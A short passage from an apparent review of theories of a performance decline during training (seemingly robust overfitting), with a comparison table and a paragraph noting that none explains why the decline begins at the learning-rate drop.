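| Fu and Wang | Gains fade | Covers small perturbations | Persists at infinite width | No prediction |
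| Lyu and Zhu | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

None of these theories explains why the decline usually begins when the learning rate drops. Li and Li, like Lee and Chung, assume a constant rate. Fu and Wang, like Lyu and Zhu, use infinitely small steps, and the stability bound grows more slowly after a drop. Wang, Li and colleagues do explain the timing, by proposing that the drop sets off memorisation, but they support this with experiments, not a proof. Adding small-batch noise and a learning-rate drop to Lee and Chung's model would test whether the two explanations are compatible.
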